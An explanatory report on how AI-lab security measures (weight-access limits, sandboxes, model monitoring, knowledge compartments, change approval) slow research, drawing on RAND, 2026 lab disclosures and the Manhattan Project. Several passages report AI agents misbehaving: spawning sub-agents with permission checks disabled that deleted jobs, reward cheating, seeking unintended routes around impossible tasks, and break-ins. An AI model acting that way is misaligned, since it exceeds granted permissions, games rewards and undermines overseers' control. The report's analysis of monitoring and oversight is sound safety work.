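The number of people with access matters even when each can send out only a limited amount of data. At 1 GB a month, one researcher would need 83 years to steal a 1 TB model. But thieves can compress weights, and part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, so RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs to take no more than a tenth of the full file size. One researcher could take that much in a little over eight years, and 50 researchers working together, or one hacker controlling their accounts, could do it in two months.

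RAND's examples are also not entirely consistent. It gives a possible limit for this kind of access as 50 accounts in one place and 100 people in another. It also suggests that total output could stay below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model, but 50 researchers using their full monthly allowance would receive 600 GB a year. A lab would have to work out its own figures.

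RAND doesn't call for fewer people to have access at SL4 or SL5, but it restricts what they can do. At SL4, every connection to the weights passes through special hardware that supports only simple requests to run the model and, if necessary, to train it. Changes to the interface's code have to wait at least 24 hours so that several people can see them and object. At SL5, no more than 50 GB of data a month may leave the isolated network. For models in public use, RAND imagines sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. In 2024, it knew of no such device.

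### What labs have disclosed

In August 2024, Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that even in the labs that took security most seriously, "hundreds of people have access to the weights". Nevo thought this was far too many, but accepted that labs did in some sense need to give hundreds of people access, including model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers. The figure is rough, more than two years old and not tied to a named company. It still shows that practice was then well short of RAND's SL3, which allows people to read the weights freely only inside an isolated room.

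In May 2025, Anthropic introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under these rules, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Anthropic calls this two-party control. The underlying standard also called for "weight access minimization", but Anthropic's account of its security measures doesn't give the number of people who could ask for access, how often they did or how long they waited.

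Two-party control makes theft harder for a lone insider. Suppose that 50 people can approve one another's requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being a thief in a given year. The group then has a 5% chance of including at least one thief, but only about a 0.1% chance of including two or more. In practice, the benefit is smaller because a dishonest researcher can request access for a real experiment, and an honest colleague will probably agree.

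Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises protection against "basic" insiders, whom it defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has persistent access, or who can request temporary access, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and is out of scope. The promise therefore excludes the people who would be included in a count of staff with access to the weights. RAND's SL3 does cover disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 is the weaker standard on this point, despite the similar name.

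According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a second employee still had to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources. Users of privileged cloud accounts also had to log in again every hour. Anthropic withheld some details of the approval rule for public safety. By February, it had also dropped the lists of specific controls required by earlier versions of its safety policy, calling them "overly rigid", but it said its ASL-3 protections remained substantially stronger than its baseline. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the next report, still lists two-party approval among ten controls. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions.

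The number of people with access has probably fallen since then. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It didn't publish the numbers before or after. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to the effort, which also covered reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. If each engineer spent two months on it, that was 25 years of work in total, but only part of it went into reducing access.

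Automated accounts belong in the count because AI agents can act with the permissions of the people who start them. A limit of 50 people means much less if each of them runs a dozen agents with the same access. The same ai.rud.is summary describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm it. The incident did not involve stolen weights.

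In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype research environments with extreme security practices, mostly to run real workloads in them and measure how much the practices reduced productivity. It also planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. The roadmap includes no results from the prototypes. Anthropic didn't focus on matching physical security for them, so the tests may miss some of the burdens of working in a secured room, such as travelling to it and being searched at the door.

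## How restrictions slow experiments

A lab can limit who reads the weights and still let most researchers work freely, if the restricted interface is good enough. Other security rules limit where an experiment can run, what it can connect to and how much it can send back. A researcher who has every permission she needs can still lose weeks because her program doesn't work under new rules. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

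### From a security rule to a failed run

Waiting for approval reduces the number of runs a researcher completes, but the access log at least records those waits. The other delays are harder to trace to access restrictions because they mostly look like engineering work or experiments that fail for no obvious reason.

Blocked internet access is a common cause of delay. A program that uses one software package often needs dozens of others, which it may try to download when it starts. Before July 2026, OpenAI ran each training or evaluation run in its own container, an isolated software environment. A model working as an agent could use a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer inside the container, while OpenAI controlled network connections separately. Some workloads ran without internet access or tools, but others needed packages or limited browsing. OpenAI supplied the packages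 from internal mirrors, which are copies of public software collections, and could provide web pages through a cache with centrally set rules.

A mirror barely slows researchers down when it holds the package they want. It can even save time, because runs no longer fail when a public website is down. New or obscure packages cause delays because somebody has to check and add them.

A network block can also distort an experiment's results without stopping it. In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which referred to Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. Suppose that 5% of the tasks in a test depend on a blocked website and the researcher doesn't know. A model that would otherwise solve 80% of the tasks will score 76%, and the researcher may blame the model. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that each hacking challenge is solvable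 before they run it, partly because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for other ways to do it. The check prevents misleading results but adds work to every new test.

Limits on exporting results have a milder effect if researchers can do their analysis on the server. The record of one long agent run might contain 100,000 tokens, or about 400 KB of plain text. RAND's example limit of 1 GB a month would cover 2,500 such records, and a large reinforcement learning run could produce far more. A researcher wouldn't read them all, but she might want to search them all after noticing something odd. If her search program is on her own computer, she would first have to get it running on the server.

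Stronger sandboxes disrupt more experiments. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. An old experiment fails if the sandbox blocks something it relies on, such as a shared folder, a saved login or a central service that hands out jobs. Repairs are harder if the person who wrote the code has left the team. Each repair can be small, but a lab may need to make hundreds of them.

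Some experiments can't move into a sandbox, such as studies of how agents behave on live websites. Researchers can sometimes simulate the real systems instead, as Anthropic did when it tested a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. A second language model generated the response to each of the first model's actions, so no real system was at risk. But a model may behave differently when it treats its environment as simulated. In its preliminary analysis of the real break-ins of that summer, Anthropic suspected that its models had kept treating their environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was real.

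### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had a security incident in its research environment. It immediately paused frontier model inference (running trained models) in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause affected a lot of research, because developers now train and test models largely by letting them write programs and use tools.

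OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others had to change first.

Over the following weeks, OpenAI set stricter permanent rules. Workloads that run model-written code need a stronger sandbox, and so does software that an attacker could take over through a model's outputs. The company separated riskier workloads from the internet so that a single compromised program can't get online by itself. It also reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might have weaknesses. The strictest rules apply to work with Astra, a model that OpenAI was then preparing to release, and to everything related to hacking.

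OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Meeting these standards caused the "great cost and delays" that OpenAI acknowledged in August. This is the clearest statement by a leading lab that security restrictions have slowed its research, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the delay to customers and investors. But it did not publish how many weeks it lost, how many workloads it paused or how many engineers were involved.

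Not every pause should be attributed to access controls. OpenAI's statement was about the security of its research environments, but during the two-week pause it also extended its monitoring, and the largest run was waiting partly for more evidence that the models were well behaved. A lab with convenient access controls might have paused for those reasons too.

Most of the delay from the restrictions themselves probably came from moving experiments to new environments. Suppose a lab has 200 workloads to move and its engineers can move ten a week. The last ones restart after 20 weeks, and the average workload is idle for 10.5 weeks. Doubling the number of engineers might halve the delay, but the extra engineers would have to come from other projects. By contrast, a researcher who loses her standing access to a folder can usually ask for it back the same day. OpenAI didn't break down the delay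 by measure, so this comparison is based on how the work is done rather than on data.

Most of the work of moving a workload to the stronger sandbox only has to be done once, and new experiments can start from a template that already works. Some things still slow experiments, such as missing packages and tasks that need the internet, but OpenAI's account came too early to show by how much.

### The cost of monitoring

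OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

Suppose a lab sets aside 600 chips for monitored work. If the monitors use about 100 of them, researchers have 500 left for experiments, which is 17% less computing power than they would have without monitoring. If the lab has 2,000 chips in total, the monitors use 5% of them.

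A lab can plan for this overhead and buy more chips to cover it, if it can get them, but it can't do the same when a researcher's program stops working. Monitoring does occasionally interrupt people. OpenAI's most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption if someone can explain it quickly, but it can stop an expensive run if nobody can.

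Good monitoring may also let a lab keep some access open. Anthropic's outside testers normally work in sealed environments, but when a hacking evaluation needs the internet, the company considers whether the testers can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. If access is granted on that basis, the added monitoring allows an experiment that a sealed environment would have prevented.

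### What has restarted

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported on their paused work near the end of August:

| Paused work | State at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models that execute code or use internet tools | Some workloads running under new rules, a significant number still paused |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Running again after two weeks |
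| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold |
| Anthropic: hacking evaluations of unreleased models | Running again, inside and outside the company |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Paused for several weeks; most reinforcement learning running again, some environments waiting for manual review or a better detector |

On August 7, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily held Astra back. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, and that demand for it was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

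The launch came within five weeks, so the restrictions did not stop OpenAI from finishing its most important model. Other research may still have been behind, because a lab will put work on a major release ahead of side projects. The largest planned run may also have been meant for a later model, and it is unclear from public reports whether that run has restarted.

OpenAI delayed another release, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The delay was therefore about how the model acted and does not count as a cost of access controls.

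A pause can save time later. In April 2026, before the summer's incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. More than 10% of the environments had problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on one model after it learned to cheat in this way. If the freeze prevented a few more losses like that, the time saved offset part of the month.

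### Six weeks or three days

Anthropic announced a further delay in November 2026. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security around its weights and the model's alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, called a complete stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing down enough to manage the risks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

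Anthropic's decision to delay training didn't follow from a specific security incident, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay of the model's release, but Anthropic had delayed the start of training. Anthropic had separately held back the release of some models, and had limited its employees' use of one while it strengthened its controls.

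The security work includes restricted clusters for the weights. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal, and it plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Restricted clusters could create the same problem OpenAI had, because every program that uses the weights has to work inside those clusters. Anthropic may save time by solving some of these problems before a large run begins, since a run that stops halfway can leave thousands of chips idle.

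Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models the pace of AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that their model's median estimate of the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. If pretraining starts six weeks late, the next model may also arrive about six weeks late, and Anthropic may lose customers in the meantime. But its staff can still test ideas on small models, improve their training methods and train existing models further, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn. If research continued at 94% of normal speed for those 42 days, Anthropic would lose only about 2.5 days of progress. Other companies can also keep working, so the date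 when somebody first builds a dangerous model may hardly change.

The pause might set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement doesn't rule this out, though inventing a pause would be embarrassing for Anthropic after a public commitment.

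For 14 days after finishing a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it to develop further models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from Lifland's group and estimated that the rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days. None of these estimates measures how much access controls slow research, because Anthropic chose the length of the 14-day wait and will use the time for several purposes. Another of its experiments is closer to an ordinary access restriction.

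In this model, a two-week restriction has a larger effect than a six-week delay, because the waiting period applies again to every new AI model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Gould and Bostock point out that even the waiting period has a limited effect, because researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. The estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up research, but the difference between single and repeated delays matters for any lab. An access rule that takes 5% of researchers' time takes 2.6 weeks a year, so after about two years and four months it has taken more time than a single six-week stop.

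### Does strict security slow safety research most?

*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that strict security slows safety research most. There are good reasons to expect this. Some safety researchers need open-code access to the strongest models, and others work with outside partners. A company under commercial pressure might also fix its product teams' tools first.

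The events of 2026 partly support the argument. Testing whether a model can hack into computers is safety research, and OpenAI's strictest rules cover all such work. Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations after that summer's incidents, and its outside testers had to accept new practices before resuming. Researchers who study more dangerous abilities are likely to face more restrictions.

OpenAI's first pause may have disrupted other safety research less. It covered runs that could execute code or use internet tools, so a researcher who only fed text to a model and studied its activations could apparently have continued, unless her experiment relied on a service that OpenAI removed. The pause seems to have hindered people who study agents, whether for safety or to make them more capable, more than it hindered interpretability researchers, although interpretability is the usual example of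 research that strict security would harm.

OpenAI also chose to move safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. In the hypothetical lab with 200 workloads, suppose that 40 are for safety research. If the lab moved workloads in random order, these 40 would wait an average of 10.5 weeks, like all the others. If they go first, their average wait drops to 2.5 weeks, while the average for the remaining 160 rises to 12.5 weeks and the total delay stays the same.

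This is the best evidence against the LessWrong argument, because it shows that a lab's management can decide who waits. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI didn't publish how many safety workloads had moved or how well they ran afterwards. Going first helps only during the move, and safety researchers may still face more friction in the new environments if their experiments change more often. But restrictions can come with more staff for safety. In the spring, Anthropic temporarily moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security.

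Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a second person inspecting every command that a researcher enters. Suppose the researcher enters 200 commands a day and each inspection takes 15 seconds. If the inspector is always available, she loses 50 minutes a day, and the lab has to pay someone to watch. If she waits an average of two minutes for each inspection, she loses six hours and 40 minutes, nearly the whole working day. She could combine several commands into one request, but in exploratory work she often needs to see the result of one command before choosing the next.

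None of the measures OpenAI announced in August restricted its own staff nearly this much. The closest was its monitoring of models, in which software checks every step and people see only the alerts. Greenblatt's example therefore shows how bad the delays could become if a lab relied on human inspection for everything, but it doesn't describe the 2026 restrictions.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues that weights are worth protecting despite the drawbacks. OpenAI's experience over the summer is weak evidence on this because the company was mainly trying to contain its own models, not keep thieves out, though some of the same measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic and cutting standing privileges, also make theft harder. Anthropic's delay is more relevant because weight security was one of its two main purposes. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley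 argued that protecting weights is becoming more necessary because US companies have made it harder for Chinese companies to copy their models by training on the outputs, which leaves theft as the alternative.

People who care mostly about safety research have their own reason to want secure weights. A careful lab that is ahead of its competitors can use some of its lead for safety work, but it loses the lead if a competitor steals its best model. Suppose the lab is 13 weeks ahead and could rule out theft by spending six weeks on security. If all research stopped for those six weeks, the lab would keep seven weeks of its lead. Judged only by the expected lead, this is worth doing if the probability of theft would otherwise be above 46%. But if most research continued and the lab lost only three days of progress, a probability above about 3% would be enough. Much of the disagreement about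 weight security may therefore be about how much research can continue while a lab improves its defences.

Competition makes the decision harder. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, once committed the company to pausing training if the models outgrew its ability to control them. According to Axios, Anthropic rolled that commitment back in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. On this view, a careful company that falls behind because of higher security also loses influence.

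OpenAI paused for two weeks, stayed in the race, and launched Astra soon afterwards. But Anthropic, its closest rival, paused part of its own reinforcement learning for several weeks at around the same time, so it wasn't using the whole summer to get ahead. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's leaders wrote again in November that they had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with their next flagship model. These cases show that a leading lab can stay in the race after a short delay when its main competitor slows down too, but they don't show what would happen to a lab that accepted the restrictions alone for a year.

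Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), but he wanted slowdowns that are predictable and that outsiders can verify across the leading companies. He also thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. If he was right, the labs had slowed their work without yet getting all the protection they needed, and they still had more to do to move experiments into secure environments.

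## What is lost when researchers cannot share knowledge

AI labs protect what their staff know about building models as well as the models themselves, largely by limiting who may read or discuss what. A researcher's program may run perfectly in a secure environment while she lacks a fact that a colleague discovered last month. These limits often cause neither an access request nor a failed run, so the harm they do to research is even harder to measure than the harm from restricting weights and experiments.

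### Why methods are harder to restrict than weights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) covers the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model architecture, a way of choosing training data, or a technique that makes a finished model answer faster. RAND cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

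A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and guard those, but a training method is often spread across source code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. A cap on outgoing data doesn't help much to protect a method either. A two-page description takes up about 10 KB, so 100,000 of them would fit under a cap of 1 GB a month.

RAND found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is simple enough that someone could leak it in a conversation at a party. A custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to memorize and leak.

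RAND lists 44 ways of stealing research secrets, 38 of which come from its earlier work on model weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching people or talking to them, such as reading a screen over someone's shoulder or drawing a researcher out in conversation. The experts RAND consulted thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including what former employees know.

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen method is useless without chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has those can apply it to every later model. The secret loses its value once another lab makes the same discovery, which may take weeks or years.

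### What a compartment costs

RAND's main recommendation is to divide knowledge into compartments. If a lab splits 500 researchers evenly into ten compartments, only 50 people know a particular secret. At the 0.1% yearly risk per person assumed earlier for weights, the chance that the secret gets out in a given year drops from 39% to about 5%.

By the same arithmetic, restricting access makes mistakes less likely to be found. If each colleague who can read about an experiment has a 0.5% chance of noticing an error in it, 500 colleagues will find the error 92% of the time and 50 will find it only 22% of the time. This exaggerates the loss, because a specialist in the same compartment is much more likely to notice an error than a casual reader. Still, specialists can share a wrong assumption that an outsider would question.

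Compartments are even worse for combining ideas. Suppose a discovery depends on two facts, each known to one randomly chosen researcher. The chance that both researchers are in the same compartment is 49 in 499, or about 10%. If the discovery depends on three facts known to three people, the chance that all three are in the same compartment is about 1%. In practice, a lab would reduce this loss by grouping people who need each other's results, but it can do this only for the connections it expects.

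Researchers also repeat each other's work. If researchers in all ten compartments have the same plausible idea and each group spends two weeks finding out that it fails, an early warning from the first group would have saved the others 18 weeks in total. Some repetition is useful as a check, but ten attempts are usually too many. RAND's analysis treats knowing what doesn't work as part of an insight, so a lab that fully protects its insights also has to hide its failures from most of its own staff.

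A lab can recover some of these losses by letting a few people belong to several compartments. A research director with access to all ten could connect knowledge from any of the 45 possible pairs, but a foreign intelligence service that recruited her would also gain access to all ten.

### Five levels of separation

RAND applies the same five security levels to research secrets as to weights. To show what changes from one level to the next, it follows a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she wants to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

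| Level | How the lab separates knowledge | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments, but secure systems that require a login | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files |
| 2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Compartments with codewords, access lists and their own nondisclosure agreements | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
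| 4 | Separate encryption keys, and software that tracks copies of secret files | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a unique marker |
| 5 | Separate secure buildings, staff and suppliers | Administrators pass on her request, a security officer reviews the summary, and it crosses on a storage device under a two-person rule |

RAND expects the first two levels to impose little burden, with noticeable constraints beginning at level 3. It thinks levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation works. At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in the other compartment.

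The example doesn't include waiting times, but if each exchange at level 3 took two working days and she needed three exchanges, she would wait six working days for something she might have learned in a ten-minute conversation. The summary can also mislead her, because its writer has to guess which details matter for her work and she can't ask about a detail she doesn't know exists.

Several level 4 measures would also affect daily work outside the compartments. Staff would need approval for some foreign travel, reviewers would check papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work, and nobody working on sensitive insights could use an outside company's cloud-based coding assistant. RAND also suggests planting slightly altered training recipes to trace leaks. A lab that did this would have to make sure its own researchers didn't train models with the altered recipes.

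The lab's own AI tools need limits as well. RAND warns that an internal assistant with access to most of the code could reveal one compartment's secrets to someone in another. But restricting what the assistant can read also makes it less able to detect when two teams are solving the same problem.

At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments cannot belong to any other, except perhaps a closely related one. Transfers are rare and need a formal review, sometimes followed by a cooling-off period. RAND calls this restriction particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. For example, someone designing a new architecture has to consider the training method, the data and the chips that will run the finished model. If each of these is in a separate compartment, nobody can weigh them against each other. Putting them all in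 one compartment lets the designer do her job, but so many people may then know the secrets that the compartment protects little.

### Agreement about the cost, disagreement about its worth

RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten filled in worksheets. The experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was for attackers of different strengths and how well defences would work. RAND compared the two sets of ratings to find levels that were too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and asked participants to comment on a draft.

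The experts agreed on most of levels 1 and 2 and on the need for fairly sophisticated compartments. They disagreed about expensive physical protections, such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. People from the intelligence world mostly thought these were essential for defending against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary or worth the money.

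Measures likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture were also highly controversial. Experts who stressed security and those who stressed its drawbacks generally agreed that security was needed and that its drawbacks would be significant. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the drawbacks in a particular organisation. This dispute is narrower than the one over weights in 2024, when experts' estimates of the drawbacks themselves varied widely.

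Such a dispute can persist even if everyone accepts the same cost estimate. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers who cost $500,000 a year each, and compartments take up 5% of their time. The compartments then cost $12.5 million a year. If a theft of the lab's methods would cost it $500 million, the compartments have to cut the yearly probability of theft by 2.5 percentage points to pay for themselves. If a theft would cost only $50 million, they have to cut it by 25 points, which may be more than the entire risk.

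The agreement that strict compartments hinder research is useful evidence, but it doesn't show by how much. RAND lists only one participant under AI research and one under AI safety, and most of the rest under some branch of security. The ratings covered attacks and defences, not lost research time.

### OpenAI's restricted projects

Some of the best evidence from inside an AI lab comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI's "information tenting". For example, while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, in 2024, only people cleared for the project could discuss it with the team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

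Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. McKay quotes one person familiar with them, who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI has since refined the system. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tents separated even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

These accounts describe the same measures and probably rely largely on the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They also don't estimate the time lost. But the complaint about "everything or nothing" points to a specific fault. If a researcher needs one result from a secret project, its leaders must either let her into all of it or refuse. A written summary like Dr. Chen's would give her something in between, though she would have to wait for it.

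OpenAI finished o1 despite the tent and released it in 2024. The model reasons at length before it answers, and RAND cites the general idea of such reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy. A tent may therefore protect the basic idea only until the product comes out, though it can protect the details of the training for longer. After the release, a lab could reduce the loss to its research by sharing part of what the tent covers with its own staff.

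According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI sped up its security changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly trained on data from ChatGPT. Tents would not have prevented this kind of copying, because it uses answers the model gives to customers. They make more sense as a defence against spies, careless talk and employees who leave for a competitor.

### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

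The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is a famous test of compartmentalization in urgent research. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the rules in detail. Civilian officials began requiring strict compartmentalization in uranium research in June 1940. After the Army took over in 1942, the project's leader, General Leslie Groves, extended it to almost every activity.

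Groves wanted each person to know everything they needed for their job and nothing else. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work, and managers divided the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody saw too much. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and the product. Workers who believed this account were probably less likely to recognise some kinds of mistake.

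In June 1943, Groves agreed on rules for exchanging information between the Chicago laboratory, which worked on nuclear reactors, and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. The rules allowed only exchanges that would help both laboratories, and named the people who could take part. For the most sensitive matters, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Even Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict.

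Los Alamos was more open internally. *Documents from Restricted Data*, by the historian Wellerstein, describes a memo from the same month in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle way between the free exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling" compartments. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on its technical work. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. The Nuclear Museum reports that white badges, which usually went to senior scientists and engineers, also admitted their holders to Oppenheimer's lectures on the project's progress and problems.

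Los Alamos was therefore something like one large compartment, with relatively free discussion inside and strict limits on what came in. Those limits also caused problems, because Groves banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from the other sites, information that OSTI's history calls vital to Los Alamos.

The openness also carried a security risk. The National Counterintelligence Center judges that the most useful Soviet spying of the war took place at Los Alamos, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs and the Army sergeant David Greenglass passed on secrets. Soviet agents also got information from the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. Tighter compartments might have left Fuchs with less to give away, but he would still have known his own part of the work.

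The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks that security staff uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance. Compartments did not prevent all leaks, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without them.

Many scientists thought secrecy hindered their work too much. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy depressed him and made a very difficult job harder. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 exempting more people from the restrictions. After the war, the physicist James Franck conceded that the officers needed to be strict, but said that secrecy had wasted talent and precious time.

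Groves believed that compartments made people more efficient because they concentrated on their own work, though he had an interest in defending his policy. This may be true for some tasks. A one-hour weekly meeting of 200 scientists uses 200 working hours, the equivalent of five full-time staff, but a single useful idea from it could save far more.

### Did secrecy delay the bomb?

Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped develop the first nuclear reactor, made the strongest claim. He told a committee of Congress after the war that "we could have had it eighteen months earlier", which would have been February 1944 rather than August 1945, when the United States used the bomb. In his account, scientists did not realise that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in one type of bomb, because the facts they needed to put together were in different compartments.

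The example probably concerns the years before Groves. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* lists large-scale separation of uranium-235 among the three questions that shaped the research after June 1940. If Szilard meant this period, his testimony is evidence against the milder civilian rules but only weak evidence about the stricter ones that followed. Szilard was also not a neutral witness. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes him as an outspoken opponent of the Army's compartmentalization who spent much of the war frustrated and on the margins of the project. It also reports that Groves disliked him from the start.

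The National Counterintelligence Center reports the 18 months as Szilard's assertion, alongside Groves's defence, without judging between them. The historian Stanley Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. This makes it harder to infer that lost research time delayed the bomb. Suppose the plants needed 30 months to produce enough material and the scientists needed 24 months to design the bomb. If both started together, secrecy could have delayed the design by six months without delaying the bomb.

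A late decision to build the plants would have delayed everything, which is the kind of delay Szilard described. But an earlier insight would have saved 18 months only if the government had acted on it at once. The United States was not yet at war for much of this period, and officials might have hesitated to pay for huge factories based on an untested idea.

Historians can't check the figure, because there was no second Manhattan Project with the same people, money and materials but open discussion. Comparing Los Alamos with the more restricted sites doesn't help much, because they did different work. An AI lab has a better chance of measuring the effect of restricting access, because it could open its records of failed experiments to a randomly chosen half of its teams and count how often teams in each half repeat something another team has already tried.

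## Change approval and the speed of software delivery

A researcher who can read everything she needs may still have to wait for permission to change something. Software companies and banks have required approval for changes for decades, and researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of technology workers about how they deliver software and what slows them down. These surveys are some of the best available evidence on how much approval slows work, although they cover ordinary software such as websites and payment systems, not model training.

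### Why firms require approval

One reason to require approval for changes is to prevent fraud. A programmer who could both write and release a bank's payment code could send a little of each payment to her own account. Under separation of duties, someone other than the author has to approve each change, so a thief needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. Regulators and industry bodies often require this. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) gives two examples, the security standard for payment cards and a risk framework that US federal agencies use. DORA is a research programme on software delivery that Google acquired in 2018. DevOps is a way of working in which the people who write software and the people who run it work closely together, automate routine work and release small changes often.

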